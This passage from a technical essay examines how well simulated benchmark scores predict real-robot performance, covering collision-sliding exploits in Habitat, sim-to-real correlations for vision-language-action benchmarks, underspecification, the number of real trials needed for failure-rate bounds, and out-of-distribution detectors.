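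The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on which policies are compared. Across Gervet and colleagues' four end-to-end versions, benchmark scores and results in the one real home have a Pearson correlation of −0.97, meaning that versions that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. Adding the classical and modular systems, which both succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts in that home, changes the correlation to +0.41. Both correlations are based on ten real attempts per policy.

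A simple model shows why choosing by simulated score is risky when policies can overfit. Write each simulated score as

S(π) = R(π) + b(π)

where b is the amount by which simulation flatters the policy π. A constant b leaves the ranking intact. But suppose real success varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 points, b varies with a standard deviation of 10, and the two are independent. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then 0.45. A candidate that is 10 points better in simulation is on average only 2 points better on the robot, and the top scorer probably has a large b.

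### A mismatch caused mainly by physics

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine policies trained in the Habitat simulator to drive to a given point. Some used colour images, some a depth camera, and some depth that another network had estimated from colour images. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a room in three arrangements, scanned each one, and ran the same routes in the room and in the scans, with 405 runs in the room and 405 in the scans.

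The first tests used settings close to those of a 2019 competition held in Habitat. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score, which also gives credit for short routes.

Much of the mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, which policies could exploit to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact. When Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding in the simulated tests, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. The policies and scans stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from better images.

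Kadian and colleagues' results show little sign of a visual gap. With sliding off, the three policies that used colour images had route scores of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.64 in simulation and 0.33, 0.44 and 0.61 in reality. The scene was simple, though, and the simulated images came from scans of the same room. Scan quality mattered, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned mesh lowered the correlation between simulated and real scores by 23%. The improved correlations are somewhat optimistic, because the team picked the best of 22 combinations of settings by comparing them with the same real runs.

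### Testing policies trained on real images

Many recent benchmarks evaluate policies trained mainly on data from real robots. Rendered images are unfamiliar to these policies, so their scores in simulation tend to be too low, whereas a policy trained in simulation can score too high by using rendering artefacts. A benchmark that correctly ranks policies trained on real data may therefore still rank policies trained in simulation badly.

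SIMPLER, one of the first such benchmarks for robot arms, pastes the background from a real photograph behind simulated objects. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared it with two others, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks. The tests changed the appearance of the scene, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. The Spearman correlations with real results were:

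| Benchmark | Changed appearance | Average over all available tests |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Ranking five policies at random gives a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single correlation of that size is not strong evidence. The real-world success rates are also uncertain, since each policy had only five attempts per task and type of change.

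PolaRiS is meant to make simulated images look more like real ones. Jain and colleagues record a video of a scene and reconstruct it by Gaussian splatting, then add simulated objects and a splat model of the robot. They built copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy. But at first, the ranking of policies trained on real data in the copies did not reliably match their ranking in the real scenes.

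They traced the problem to the images by replacing part of the setup with simulation, in a test like the one Zhang and colleagues had done on a Baxter arm. One policy controlled a robot on three tasks. It did as well as before with real images and simulated motion, but its performance dropped by about 25% with simulated images and real motion.

To address this, they trained each policy for 1,000 more steps on a mix of simulated and real data at a ratio of 1 to 9. The simulated data was about 350 demonstrations from 15 scenes, none of which were used in the test. After this training, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the six test scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one.

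A little of this training makes rendered images familiar to the policy, but too much made the scores less informative again. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the correlation declined when training continued for too long. The comparison of SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM showed a similar pattern. On REALM, ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With twenty, the policies reacted to changes in the scene less realistically than with no extra training, probably because they had begun to overfit to the simulator.

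Simulated scores seem to predict real results much better when the simulation matches the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation with real results of −0.48 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.90 for a simulation built to mirror the real experiments. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, but it pools tests of different difficulty, which can raise a correlation even when the simulation ranks the policies wrongly within each test. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, but its values for opening and closing things are less certain.

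Averages can also hide disagreement on individual tasks. Wu and colleagues' simulator ranked the six kinds of policy by average success in the same order as in real trials, but for pushing a blue cube, the published rates give a Spearman correlation of only 0.14 between simulated and real success. Chance accounts for some of that disagreement, since each policy had only 20 real attempts, but an engineer who needs a robot for one particular job can't rely on the average.

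### Policies with equal scores

Two policies with the same simulated score may have learned different things, because many networks can fit the same training data. This is called underspecification. Song and colleagues' artificial task is a simple case, since many policies are equally good on its training level. The random starting weights or the order of the training images can determine which network a training run produces, and the differences between these networks appear only when conditions change.

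Agents that score alike on one set of simulated images can score very differently on another. Dai and colleagues' five Jaco agents shared the same training setup and did almost equally well on randomised images, but some missed far more targets than others on the simulator's default look. Both tests used the same renderer, so they don't show how far such agents would differ on images from a real camera.

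Policies with different designs can also score about the same in simulation but differently on real robots. In Kadian and colleagues' original settings, a colour-image policy and a depth policy had route scores of 0.69 and 0.70 in simulation, but 0.44 and 0.64 in reality. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning and Diffusion Policy were about a point apart in simulation and 20 points apart on the robots. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, although some were good and others poor on a real arm. They had first trained the policies further on LIBERO's data, which may have evened out the simulated scores.

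None of these studies reports training one design several times in simulation and testing each resulting policy on a robot. Until someone does, it is safest to treat a real test as evidence about only the set of weights tested, because retraining with the same data and settings may produce a policy that depends on different features.

Comparing several copies can also reveal likely errors without labels. If the copies score equally in simulation but choose clearly different movements for the same camera image, at least some of them are probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

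### What real trials can establish

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
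| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Wu and colleagues' best policies succeeded in all 20 attempts on some tasks. That result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. One failure in 30 attempts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to 14.9%. To reach a bound of 1%, an engineer needs 299 attempts with no failures or 473 with one. At the 15 minutes per attempt that Gervet and colleagues allowed, 299 attempts take about 75 hours.

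The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a representative sample of the robot's future work. If they all took place in one room on one afternoon, the bound applies only to that camera, light and room. Thirty successes under white ceiling lamps put no bound on the failure rate in low evening sun.

Spreading the attempts over several places helps, but repeated attempts in one place still provide less information than the same number in different places. If each place gets m attempts, and the outcomes within a place have a correlation ρ, the effective number of attempts is roughly

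n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

If attempts in the same home have a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts spread over ten homes are equivalent to about 77 independent attempts. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4% rather than 1%. One attempt in each of 300 homes would keep the bound near 1%.

Robots that run the same policy also tend to fail together. Suppose each of 100 robots fails on 1% of days. If the causes are independent, about one robot fails on a typical day, and the others can take over its work. If the robots fail because a certain angle of winter sun hides a cue that the policy relies on, all 100 may stop on the same few days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so trials with one robot can't distinguish them.

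Simulation can reduce the number of real attempts needed if it predicts individual outcomes. An engineer repeats each real attempt in simulation from the same starting position, then runs many more simulated attempts. If the real attempts had unusually easy starts, their simulated counterparts will score above the simulated average, and the engineer can correct the real average. At best, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between paired simulated and real outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the number of real attempts needed by about half, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. Gervet and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 for their modular system, but from only ten paired attempts in one home, with a single real failure.

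### Changes after deployment

Any change to the images can make an earlier result obsolete. A replacement camera may have a different field of view. Gervet and colleagues had to retrain their end-to-end policy because the benchmark's camera covered 79° horizontally and the robot's only 42°. A firmware update can alter the tone curve, exposure or sharpening without any visible change to the robot. Using simulated cameras, Liu and colleagues found that even a modest change in the tone curve can make a detector perform worse. Dirt on the lens softens edges, and the seasons change the direction and colour of daylight.

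After a change of camera or firmware, engineers can repeat the matched test described earlier. They photograph the same scenes before and after the change and compare the policy's actions. The old trials remain reasonable evidence if the actions hardly differ, but a large difference means the robot needs new trials. Dirt builds up and seasons change gradually, so engineers need to check for their effects while the robot is working.

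One common approach is to measure how unusual the network's activations are:

m² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the activation vector for the current image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on a set of reference images. The robot stops or asks for help when m² exceeds a threshold.

The choice of reference images determines what an alarm means. If the reference images are simulated, the detector may flag every camera image, including those the policy handles well, because activations on simulated and real images are often easy to tell apart. If they are camera images from the acceptance trials, the detector can detect that conditions have changed since then, but it treats any overfitting to the renderer already present in those trials as normal.

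A detector based on simulated images can also miss a shortcut. In the mug example, suppose the activations are only the apparent position of the handle and the position of the bright spot, with normally distributed noise. A threshold that flags 5% of simulated images then flags only about 21% of real ones, although the spot is useless in all the real images. The detector misses the rest because each position looks ordinary by itself and the two often agree by chance.

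At 15 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one normal image in a thousand raises 54 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several flagged images in a row helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring images are so similar that the detector tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose conditions are unsuitable in 1% of tasks, and the detector catches 90% of these but also stops the robot in 5% of normal tasks. Only about 15% of its alarms are justified, so operators may start to ignore them.
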